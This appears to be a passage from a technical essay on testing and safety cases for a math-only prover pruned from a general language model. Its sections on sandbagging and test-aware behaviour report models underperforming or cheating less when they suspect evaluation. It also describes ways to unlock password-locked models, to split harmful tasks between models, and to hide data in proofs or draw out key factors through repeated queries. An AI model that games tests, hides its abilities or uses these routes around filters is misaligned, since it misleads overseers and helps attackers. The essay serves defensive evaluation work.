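The unwanted skills include cyberattack, persuasion, planning and acting with tools, and knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons. The WMDP benchmark (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) covers some of these with multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity, which are safe to publish but draw on knowledge close to the dangerous kind. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the biology questions test only facts, while real misuse may also depend on skills such as using tools. A team therefore also needs practical tasks, such as breaking into a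 practice computer system, changing readers' minds about an issue, or completing a computer task that takes many commands.

A prover needs some programming and planning, so the list should name the unwanted form of each skill, such as exploiting a flaw in software or carrying out a plan on a computer. Codebreaking is a harder case because much of it is mathematics. Extraction can't remove codebreaking while keeping number theory, so the team can only measure how well the model does it.

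To test mathematical ability, the team needs new theorem statements at the level of the intended work. The extracted model and the original get the same number of attempts to prove each one, and Lean checks the proofs.

### Measuring residual capability

Testing a pruned model in only one format is not enough, because the model may retain the knowledge needed to answer a question but fail to put the answer in the required form. This kind of failure may be why the math version of DeepSeek-R1 did so badly on computer tasks.

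O'Brien and colleagues had the opposite problem, a test that was too easy to pass. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. On WMDP's four-option biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusted for length.

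The defences ranked differently on the two versions of the test. Filtering did better when the answer options were hidden. Circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text, did better on multiple choice and when the prompt contained 16 solved examples. Solved examples are especially useful for testing a pruned model because they show it the expected form of the answer.

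When a model's accuracy is near chance, its loss on the text of the correct answer can still reveal partial knowledge, because the loss changes gradually. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) recorded this loss in *DETER*.

The team should also test the model with the relevant facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A math-only model that reasons well would probably do the same. The team should report this result separately, because it shows what the model could do for someone with a search engine, not what its weights contain.

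Practical tasks need many attempts. If the model succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time will usually look incapable in a single trial, but a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. This matters most for tasks such as breaking into a computer, where the user can easily tell which attempt worked. If a model fails n times in a row, the team can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below about 3/n. It takes about 300 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 1 percent and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1 percent.

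### Designing a relearning test

Fine-tuning a model on chemistry teaches it chemistry, so an improvement does not by itself show that the model had kept any. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem for facts by using questions whose answers don't help with one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the questions, then fine-tuned the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. If accuracy on those 157 rises, the model must have had the answers before fine-tuning.

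They summarise the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning) / (accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning)

This rate does not correct for guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing still scores 25 percent, which is a recovery rate of 36 percent if the original scores 70. A better measure subtracts the guessing score g from both:

recovered share = (accuracy after fine-tuning − g) / (accuracy of the original − g)

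If the original scores 70 percent and the fine-tuned model 61, the recovery rate is 87 percent and the recovered share is 80 percent.

Deeb and Roger also tried their test on a model that they had trained to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 percent. They warn that the test could fail if a model hid each fact in a different place. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practising some programs helps with the rest, so a team has to compare how fast different models learn the skill instead.

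The result depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning difficult, with many learning rates and training lengths. The best combination restored as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did. A team that tries only one learning rate could easily mistake a poor setting for successful removal. It should try several settings and report the highest score, as Lee and colleagues did when testing distilled models.

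The choice of training text matters just as much. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared three kinds of fine-tuning after unlearning. Some models seemed robust after fine-tuning only on material they were meant to keep, but regained most of the forgotten content when the training also included the forgotten examples. This mixture was the strongest attack on every method. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding ordinary encyclopedia text to the biology text did not strengthen the attack. A tester of a math-only model should therefore try fine-tuning it on the unwanted subject alone and also on that subject mixed with mathematical solutions, the material this model was meant to keep.

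Skills can also return together. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), attacks meant to recover biology knowledge also brought back some knowledge of cybersecurity. The team should therefore test every skill on its list after each fine-tuning run.

### Comparing the model with others

If an extracted model reaches a certain chemistry score after training on two million tokens of chemistry text, that score means little without other scores to compare it with.

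| Model | Tokens needed to reach the score |
|---|---|
| Original general model | 0 |
| Extracted model | 2 million |
| Data-filtered reference model | 200 million |
| Untrained network of the same size | 20 billion |

The original model shows how much ability there was to remove. The reference model shows how fast a model learns chemistry when it starts with general language and mathematics but no chemistry. The untrained network shows what the fine-tuning text can teach on its own. Here the extracted model learns 100 times as fast as the reference, so it must have kept a lot of chemistry. If it had needed 190 million tokens, there would be little evidence that it had kept more than general skills.

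Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because a model can learn more slowly than the reference without knowing less. Glarou and Jaggi deliberately built such models by making medicine harder to learn. They removed the most strongly medical documents, a fifth of the text, from a training set. Then, at regular intervals during training, they took a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. With one billion parameters, this model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to catch up on medical text as one that had simply never seen those documents.

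Pruning could have a similar effect by accident, since a damaged network may learn everything slowly. The team can check this by teaching all the models something harmless and new, such as an invented language. If the extracted model learns the language at a third of the reference model's speed, its slow progress in chemistry is only weak evidence that pruning removed its knowledge of chemistry.

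A better control would damage both models equally. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone could prune one of each for mathematics in the same way and compare how fast they relearn biology. Any large difference would probably come from knowledge that survived pruning in the unfiltered model. These models are weak for their size, so the experiment would test a pruning method but wouldn't produce a useful prover. Training a filtered version of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 for comparison would cost about as much as training the original.

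### How larger budgets changed the conclusions

Researchers have repeatedly had to revise their judgement of a removal method after someone fine-tuned the model for longer or with better settings.

In 2024, many unlearning methods seemed successful because the models no longer gave the unwanted answers. Deeb and Roger restored at least 88 percent of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining by training such models on 628 questions for six passes. Lee and colleagues later found that methods built to resist fine-tuning weakened considerably between 40 and 500 steps of it. O'Brien and colleagues reported that other researchers could consistently undo existing defences within several hundred steps.

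Their own filtered models resisted much longer, through about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text related to biological threats. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a test of this length is practical for a model of that size.

| Work | Fine-tuning budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | 628 questions, six passes | Unlearned models regained at least 88% of their accuracy |
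| O'Brien and colleagues | 305 million tokens | Filtered models resisted throughout |
| *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* | About 0.5 million tokens | Unlearning mostly failed, while filtering and detachable modules held |
| Glarou and Jaggi, one billion parameters | As much as needed to match an unfiltered model on medical text | 0.10 million tokens after filtering, 2.09 million after suppression |

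In the experiments in the second and last rows, the effect of filtering lasted through 305 million tokens of training in one case but was undone by 100,000, about the length of a novel, in the other. The most likely reason is that the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. That loss falls quickly as a model picks up the papers' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked for specific facts, which take far more text to learn. A team testing a math-only model should therefore judge recovery by questions and tasks and use the loss as a supplement.

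Studies also disagree about how well RMU, an unlearning method, resists relearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that a model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as one treated with RMU, and a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. Glarou and Jaggi found that the RMU model needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as the filtered one. But they applied RMU to a model whose training documents had already been filtered, so it had much less medical knowledge to suppress. Extraction starts from an unfiltered model, so the result less favourable to RMU is probably the better guide.

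Even a large advantage can shrink with longer fine-tuning. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to about 16 million tokens (0.08 percent of the pretraining budget), the suppressed model was no worse at medical questions than the one trained with medical tokens removed.

A fixed budget also makes larger models look safer. The experiments with detachable modules used the same 512 passages for every model size. These passages are a smaller share of a larger model's training because it has trained on more text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes this as the budget of a limited attacker and expects even filtered models to recover partly with a substantially larger budget.

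### Checking for deliberate underperformance

A low chemistry score may also mean that the model can produce the right answer but withholds it, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can train a model to sandbag, careless unlearning can cause it, and a sufficiently capable model might do it in pursuit of a goal.

Current general models increasingly behave as though they know when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that it believed it was being tested and that this belief affected a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent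 for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how the behaviour changed.

In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns cheating, not hidden ability. But a model that behaves better when it expects a test could also perform worse when it expects a test of dangerous skills.

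Sandbagging is hard to detect without training the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The most effective way to hide the underperformance was to imitate a weaker model's answers. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours looking for the two sandbaggers without training the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and mislabeling all three normal models as sandbaggers.

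Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Examples from tests on which the model wasn't sandbagging did not work. Some honest models also improved, which made it hard to tell them apart from the sandbagging ones.

For a math-only model, it hardly matters whether the model was hiding a skill or had only lost the answer format. If one solved chemistry problem brings back its chemistry, the model still has it, because one example is too little to teach much chemistry. The relearning test should therefore begin with checkpoints after one and 16 examples for each skill. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than ones that sandbag to pursue their own goals.

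### Whether sandbagging could survive extraction

Sandbagging could survive extraction because the mechanism behind it can be small. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied eleven password-locked models. They recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance by changing the models' internal activity along one direction to match an honest reference. Accuracy stayed low until the value along that direction passed a threshold. A direction found with grade-school science questions also released hazardous knowledge, so the same lock can cover many subjects. But models that learned to sandbag in different ways had different directions.

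Expert pruning could leave a sandbagging mechanism intact if the mechanism is in the attention heads, because pruning experts keeps all of those heads. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) identified particular attention heads that can be changed to reveal hidden ability with little effect on honest performance. The calibration set might also help preserve the mechanism. Contest problems look like a test, so if the original model reacts to tests, the experts involved in that reaction may be active during calibration and score highly enough to be kept.

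Extraction could also reverse unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* found that pruning can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. An extracted model might therefore answer dangerous questions that the original model did not, so the team can't assume that extraction only removes abilities.

To sandbag, or deliberately underperform, the model would have to recognise a test, work out which score is desirable and aim for it. Extraction might remove some of the knowledge needed for this, but a strong prover would keep the reasoning ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to aim for particular scores on MMLU. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbag.

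*Propensities Please* (2026) tested a model on harmless questions, once plainly and once with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The same test would be especially clear with a math-only model, because the team already knows that it can do mathematics. If the model solves fewer problems with the note than without it, it is adjusting its performance.

McNemar's test shows whether such a difference could be chance. Let b be the number of problems the model solves only without the note, and c the number it solves only with it. The statistic is

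(b − c)² / (b + c)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level. If b is 30 and c is 12 among 400 problems, the statistic is 7.7, so a drop of just 4.5 percentage points would be detectable. A model that had lost the ability to understand the note would pass this test for a different reason, so the team should also check whether the model can say what the note means.

### Testing the model as a component

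A harmless model can still be useful to an attacker as part of a larger system. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes how an attacker can split a harmful task between two models. A strong model with safeguards does the difficult parts that look innocent, and a weaker model without safeguards does the easy parts that are harmful. Together, the models produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code and manipulative posts at much higher rates than either did alone.

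A math-only model could serve as the strong partner, working through difficult reasoning while a freely available general model looked up facts, wrote the text and operated the computer. The general model could also rewrite a dangerous problem as an abstract one that the math-only model could not recognise as dangerous.

To measure the effect, the team can give the same tasks to the math-only model alone, the general model alone, and the two together. The gain is

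gain = success rate of the pair − success rate of the better model alone

If the general model completes 10 percent of the tasks, the math-only model 2 percent and the pair 25 percent, pairing them gains 15 points over the general model alone. The team should also pair the general model with a small, publicly available prover. If that pair reaches 23 percent, the math-only model adds only two points to what an attacker could do without it.

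All these systems need the same search tools, because missing facts are the easiest weakness to fix. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their defences, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning together with relevant text in the prompt. The team should therefore repeat the test with the copy of the math-only model that relearned most.

### A worked protocol

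Neither Dong and colleagues nor Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report a relearning test on their math-pruned models. The closest published tests are on models from which researchers had removed a few subjects, such as models with detachable modules. The math version of DeepSeek-R1 with 64 experts per layer would be a good first model to test. The sizes below are suggestions, based partly on the experiments above.

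| Test | Size | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| New theorems in Lean, extracted and original model | 300 statements, 32 attempts each | After all attempts |
| Questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as multiple choice, with hidden options and with 16 solved examples | 870 per subject | After every format |
| Cyberattack and computer tasks | 100 tasks, 30 attempts each | After all attempts |
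| Persuasion, compared with text by the original model | 400 readers per model | After all readers |
| Unlocking with solved examples | 1 and 16 per skill | After both |
| Relearning, first round | 48 runs per skill, 0.5 million tokens each | After all runs |
| Relearning, second round | 4 runs per skill, up to 305 million tokens each | At 90% recovered share, or at the full budget |
| Mathematics with and without a warning note | 400 problems | After all problems |
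| Combination with a general model | 200 tasks for each system | After all tasks |

A relearning run can stop early if the skill has returned, because the result is then clear. If the skill hasn't returned, the run must continue to its planned end, since some of the methods that resisted relearning at 40 steps failed by 500.

More questions let the test detect smaller abilities. With 870 four-option questions, a model that guesses scores 25 percent on average, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. With 100 questions, the error is 4.3 points, so a true score of 30 percent would usually be indistinguishable from guessing. Testing three subjects in three formats makes nine tests. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, there is a 37 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent among the nine tests keeps the overall chance to about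 5 percent, but raises the score that counts as real knowledge to about 29 percent with 870 questions.

For the practical tasks, 3,000 failures in a row would put the average success rate below 0.1 percent, but only if the attempts were independent. Thirty attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason, so a limited budget is better spent on more tasks than on more attempts per task.

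The 48 relearning runs would cover every combination of four kinds of text, six learning rates and two ways of fine-tuning (all the weights, or LoRA). The four kinds of text would be the unwanted subject alone, the subject mixed with mathematics, a neighbouring subject, and unrelated general text. If general text alone brings a skill back, the skill was barely hidden. The three best runs would then continue with the full budget, along with one that started slowly, because the best settings for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

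Reporting the best of many runs also inflates the score. If 48 equally good runs were tested on 870 questions, the top score would be about three points above the runs' true accuracy by chance. The team should choose the best run with one set of questions and report its score on another.

The original DeepSeek-R1 and an untrained network can go through the same relearning runs as the extracted model, but there is no version of DeepSeek-R1 trained on filtered data to serve as the reference. The team could estimate the missing comparison by pruning two smaller models in the same way, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. If the unfiltered model relearns biology much faster after pruning, the method leaves biology knowledge in the model, and there is little reason to expect it to work better on DeepSeek-R1.

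These results apply only to the exact weights tested. Further training, even on mathematics alone, could change the results, so each new version must be tested again.

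## Deciding whether the extracted model is safe enough to use

To turn test scores into a decision, a team needs an argument about who may use the model and under what conditions. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation call this a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) explains the main types by comparing the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument claims that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even without restrictions, as an infant would be too weak to steal the diamond. A control argument relies on restrictions that the developer imposes, much as jail would restrain the robber.

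The case for a math-only model is mainly an inability argument with four premises:

1. The list of unwanted skills covers every way the model could do serious harm.
2. The tests would have found those skills if the model had them.
3. Nobody can restore the skills cheaply.
4. People will use the model under the conditions of the tests.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their own argument as true or false, but suggest that probabilities might be more accurate. If the premises are independent, a team that is 90 percent sure of each one should be only 66 percent sure of all four (0.9⁴). To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion, the team has to be almost 99 percent sure of each premise.

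### Whether the list covers the dangers

A list can only include dangers its writers know about. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which experts can list, and novel ones, which they may not foresee. Even some existing methods may be missing from public research because governments keep them secret.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest routes to harm first, because a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This makes sense for general models, whose abilities tend to improve together. It is less convincing for a math-only model, because extraction is meant to separate those abilities. Such a model might be unable to write a phishing email but still find a flaw in a cipher that human experts had missed.

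Extraction should remove whatever mathematics doesn't need, including skills nobody thought to list. A team can check this by testing the model on 50 non-mathematics subjects drawn at random from a university catalogue. If the model does no better than guessing on any of them, the team can be 95 percent confident that it knows fewer than 6 percent of the catalogue's non-mathematics subjects. Skills that mathematics uses, such as planning and programming, still need their own tests.

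### What failed trials prove

After 300 straight failures at a task, the team can be 95 percent confident only that the model's success rate is below about 1 percent. For n failures, the bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A rate of 1 percent is too high for a dangerous skill, since 100 attempts would still give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The amount of testing therefore has to match the expected use. If users will make N attempts and the team accepts at most a 5 percent chance that any of them succeeds, it needs

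n = N · ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58N

straight failures. That is about 5,800 failures for 100 attempts and nearly six million for 100,000, far more than a team could run on realistic cyberattacks.

These figures also assume that the attempts are independent. If the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and all ten attempts at a task always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound rises to nearly 10 percent. A single success in 300 independent trials raises the bound only from 1.0 to 1.6 percent, but it proves that the model can do the task.

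Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend demonstrating a margin of safety by testing easier versions of a task and its separate components. Suppose an attack has five stages and the model completes each one 20 percent of the time. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds about once in 3,125 attempts (0.2⁵). Confirming such a low rate directly would take about 9,400 attempts in a row that all fail, while a few hundred trials per stage give a reasonable estimate. But if the user can complete three of the stages without the model, the success rate rises to 4 percent.

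Attackers may also get more out of the model than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues note that a government might fine-tune it on a private collection of software flaws, and that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. The usual precautions are to set the highest acceptable score well below the dangerous level and to let outsiders choose the tasks. With an extracted model, the team can also give the same tests to the original general model. If the original succeeds and the extracted model fails, the tests can evidently detect the skill. If both fail, the result is no evidence that extraction removed anything.

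### Whether someone could restore the skills

Anyone with the weights and enough text can teach the model chemistry, so the third premise can only be about how much that costs. A defender of the model could argue that the cost hardly matters, because an attacker with the money for a long relearning run could instead use a freely available general model that already knows chemistry.

This reply fails if the extracted model reasons better than any freely available one. After relearning, the attacker would have both the chemistry knowledge and the stronger reasoning, which together could be more dangerous than the knowledge alone. The team should compare the relearned copy with the best public models on practical tasks. If the copy is no more useful to an attacker, even cheap relearning adds little danger. If it is clearly more useful, the premise depends entirely on how many attackers could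 afford the training.

### Whether use will match the tests

After release, users add tools, write better software around the model and combine it with newer models. Clymer and colleagues point out that techniques such as step-by-step reasoning have greatly increased what language models can do, and that testers will probably not find the best technique for every task. A model in use also receives many more inputs than it did in testing, so rare failures may appear only after release.

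These conditions are easier to control for a prover than for a general assistant, because a prover can work without a web browser, memory between sessions or further training. The developer can allow the prover to be used only within these limits and repeat the tests whenever one of them changes. But the developer can't control what other models are released. Combining the prover with a general model released next year may make an attack much more effective, so the developer has to repeat the combination test after each major release.

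### Dangerous mathematics

A math-only model could satisfy all four premises for biology, persuasion and hacking and still be dangerous because of its mathematical ability. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard, and discovering an easy way to solve one of them can provide a way to break the encryption.

General models have recently made several such discoveries. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. Anthropic estimated that the attack on the smallest version of HAWK reduced the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million (The Hacker News, 2026). The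 model took roughly 60 hours.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a leading candidate for encryption that future quantum computers can't break. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) attributes the results to unreleased Claude models. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding particular points in hundreds of dimensions. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that many practical systems use structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make them more efficient. Unlike the best practical attacks, the new one exploits those patterns. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM, a standard based on structured lattices.

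The attack needs a quantum computer and is quasi-polynomial, which means that its cost grows much more slowly than an exponential as the lattice gets larger. In simplified form, the cost is

2^(c · (log₂ n)²)

where n is the size of each structured block and c is a constant. Increasing n from 256 to 1,024 raises the exponent from 64c to 100c, or by 56 percent. For an exponential attack with cost 2^(an), the same change would quadruple the exponent. The new attack therefore becomes the better one if n is large enough, but this may happen only at sizes that nobody uses.

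*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), concludes that this is the case for ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA, which both use blocks of size 256. Even against their weakest versions, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks need. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), also remains confident in its standards.

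Another set of discoveries affects cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding the methods. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

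A perfect extraction would keep the ability to make such discoveries. The extracted model might be somewhat worse at making them without the programming and teamwork that general models can use, but a user could supply those. So once the model is good enough at mathematics, we can't argue that it is safe because it is unable to break codes. Listing the dangerous theorems wouldn't help either, since the list can't include a weakness that nobody has found.

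The same ability also helps defenders. Finding a weakness early gives people time to replace the affected system, and CIRG regards other results from the November papers as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. So the decision about a strong prover is partly about who may request such results and who sees them first. Governments may not leave that decision to developers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, the US National Security Agency is considering security clearances for this research and a first look at significant findings. The report adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI cryptography research at the agency's request.

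### What restricting the model to Lean adds

The team can also make a control argument if it restricts the model's input and output. Users submit a theorem statement in Lean, the model writes a proof, and the server returns the proof only if Lean accepts it. Users can't ask in English for a phishing email, and the server wouldn't return one. Clymer and colleagues call this approach isolation, because the model can affect the world only through a few well-monitored channels.

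A Lean file can contain comments, strings and code that runs during checking, so Lean should run in a sealed environment. The server should also remove everything except the proof and rewrite the proof in a standard format. Otherwise the proof could carry hidden text. For example, if the model chooses 1,000 variable names from 64 options each, the names can encode 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes, about the length of a paragraph. Renaming the variables by a fixed rule removes anything encoded in the names. The model could still hide information in its choices between equally valid steps, but 200 two-way choices carry only 25 bytes.

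A theorem can be harmful even if Lean confirms that its proof is valid. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only while nobody can factor a large public number into its two secret primes. A user could ask for a proof that 3,233 is the product of two smaller numbers, and the usual proof names them, 53 and 61. If the model could do the same for a real key, the proof would contain the secret primes. Returning only "proved" or "not proved" would not solve the problem, because the user could ask whether the number has a prime factor below some limit and keep halving the range. About 1,000 answers would reveal a prime factor of a 2,048-bit key.

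A filter can block statements that contain known public keys, but users can express the same problem in many other ways. It is safer to accept only statements from a project that reviewers have approved, such as the formalisation of a particular theorem. Reviewers would still have to decide whether to allow cryptographic research. Anthropic's November results were themselves mathematical proofs, and *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Lean had checked them.

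A general model behind the same server would be almost as safe as a math-only model as long as the server's restrictions held. Extraction matters when those restrictions fail, though a thief could find even a math-only model valuable for codebreaking.

### A guarded server and published weights

On a guarded server, the developer can limit the number of attempts (N), keep records and shut the model down. The limit makes the statistical bounds useful because the team knows N. If the weights are published, N has no limit, and an attacker can keep trying until something works.

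Publishing the weights also removes every restriction that isn't part of the model. Clymer and colleagues say any control argument requires secure weights, since anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the controls. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer can't effectively take an open model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. The safety case for published weights therefore has to rest only on the model's inability to cause harm, even after people fine-tune it with future methods or combine it with future models.

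The weights of DeepSeek-R1 are already public, so publishing a math-only version gives attackers almost nothing they couldn't make themselves. The decision is harder for a model extracted from a closed model such as Claude, whose mathematical ability may be well beyond that of any public model.

A developer that keeps the model on its own server still has to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. A math-only model without biological knowledge would not need that level of security for this reason, but it might need it if it could find weaknesses in widely used encryption.

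### How existing safety arguments compare

Clymer and colleagues think that capability tests can provide strong evidence of safety, but that inability arguments will stop working as models become more useful. A model able to do half of all economically valuable mental work would probably have some dangerous skills. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about control arguments and predicts that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to show that these reliably behave as intended. A math-only model could be a partial exception because it might become superhuman at proofs without getting better at persuasion, although its codebreaking would improve along with its mathematics.

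Goemans and colleagues give the most detailed template, which covers cyberattacks. They define each threat by an attacker, a method and a target. One claim is that the model can't help someone without security training find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators support this claim with practice exercises, comparing the scores with those of real people at each level. The same method would suit a math-only model because it measures how much the model helps someone as well as what it can do alone. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simpler argument based on red lines that a model must not cross, but presents it only as an illustration.

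*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist of faults in safety arguments. One is equivocation, or using a key term in two senses. For example, the claim that a model "can only do mathematics" is reassuring only if mathematics excludes codebreaking. Another is circularity. A team reasons in a circle if it skips the computer tasks because it assumes a math-only model can't do them, since those tasks are meant to test that assumption.

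Developers' policies have come to rely less on a model's inability to cause harm. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from its danger thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version had also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before the next threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to following its industry-wide recommendations. The argument that a model won't carry out sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need other support, such as monitoring and evidence about how the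 model tends to behave.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does not rely only on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That claim is the first of eight in its argument about misaligned models, and the report lists the possibility that those capabilities are stronger than believed as a limitation. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed a different section, on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Since experts with extensive private data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a math-only model should have to stay well below it.

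### Granting and withdrawing permission

Before releasing the model, the team should write down the conditions under which they would withdraw it, because Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down later. Withholding a model in the first place is easier. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

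The following table is one possible set of rules. Each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it, except that the last row doesn't depend on server controls.

| Evidence | Permitted use | What would withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|
| Secure weights, a sealed test environment and a first round of capability tests | Research by the developer's own staff, with no network access | A leak of the weights or an escape from the test environment |
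| Outside testers can get nothing from the server except checked proofs of approved statements | Guarded server for approved mathematical projects | A hidden channel, a false proof that the checker accepts, or an unreviewed result that weakens encryption in use |
| The model fails tests that the original passes, with a margin of safety for the permitted number of attempts, and adds little to a general model's success at attacks | Guarded server for vetted users who write their own statements, with review of cryptographic results | A success at a listed dangerous task, a way around the review, or a new general model that makes the combination dangerous |
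| A relearned copy is no more useful to attackers than the best public models, the model is no better than they are at codebreaking, and outside reviewers agree | Published weights | Nothing, because copies remain in circulation; new evidence can only stop later versions |
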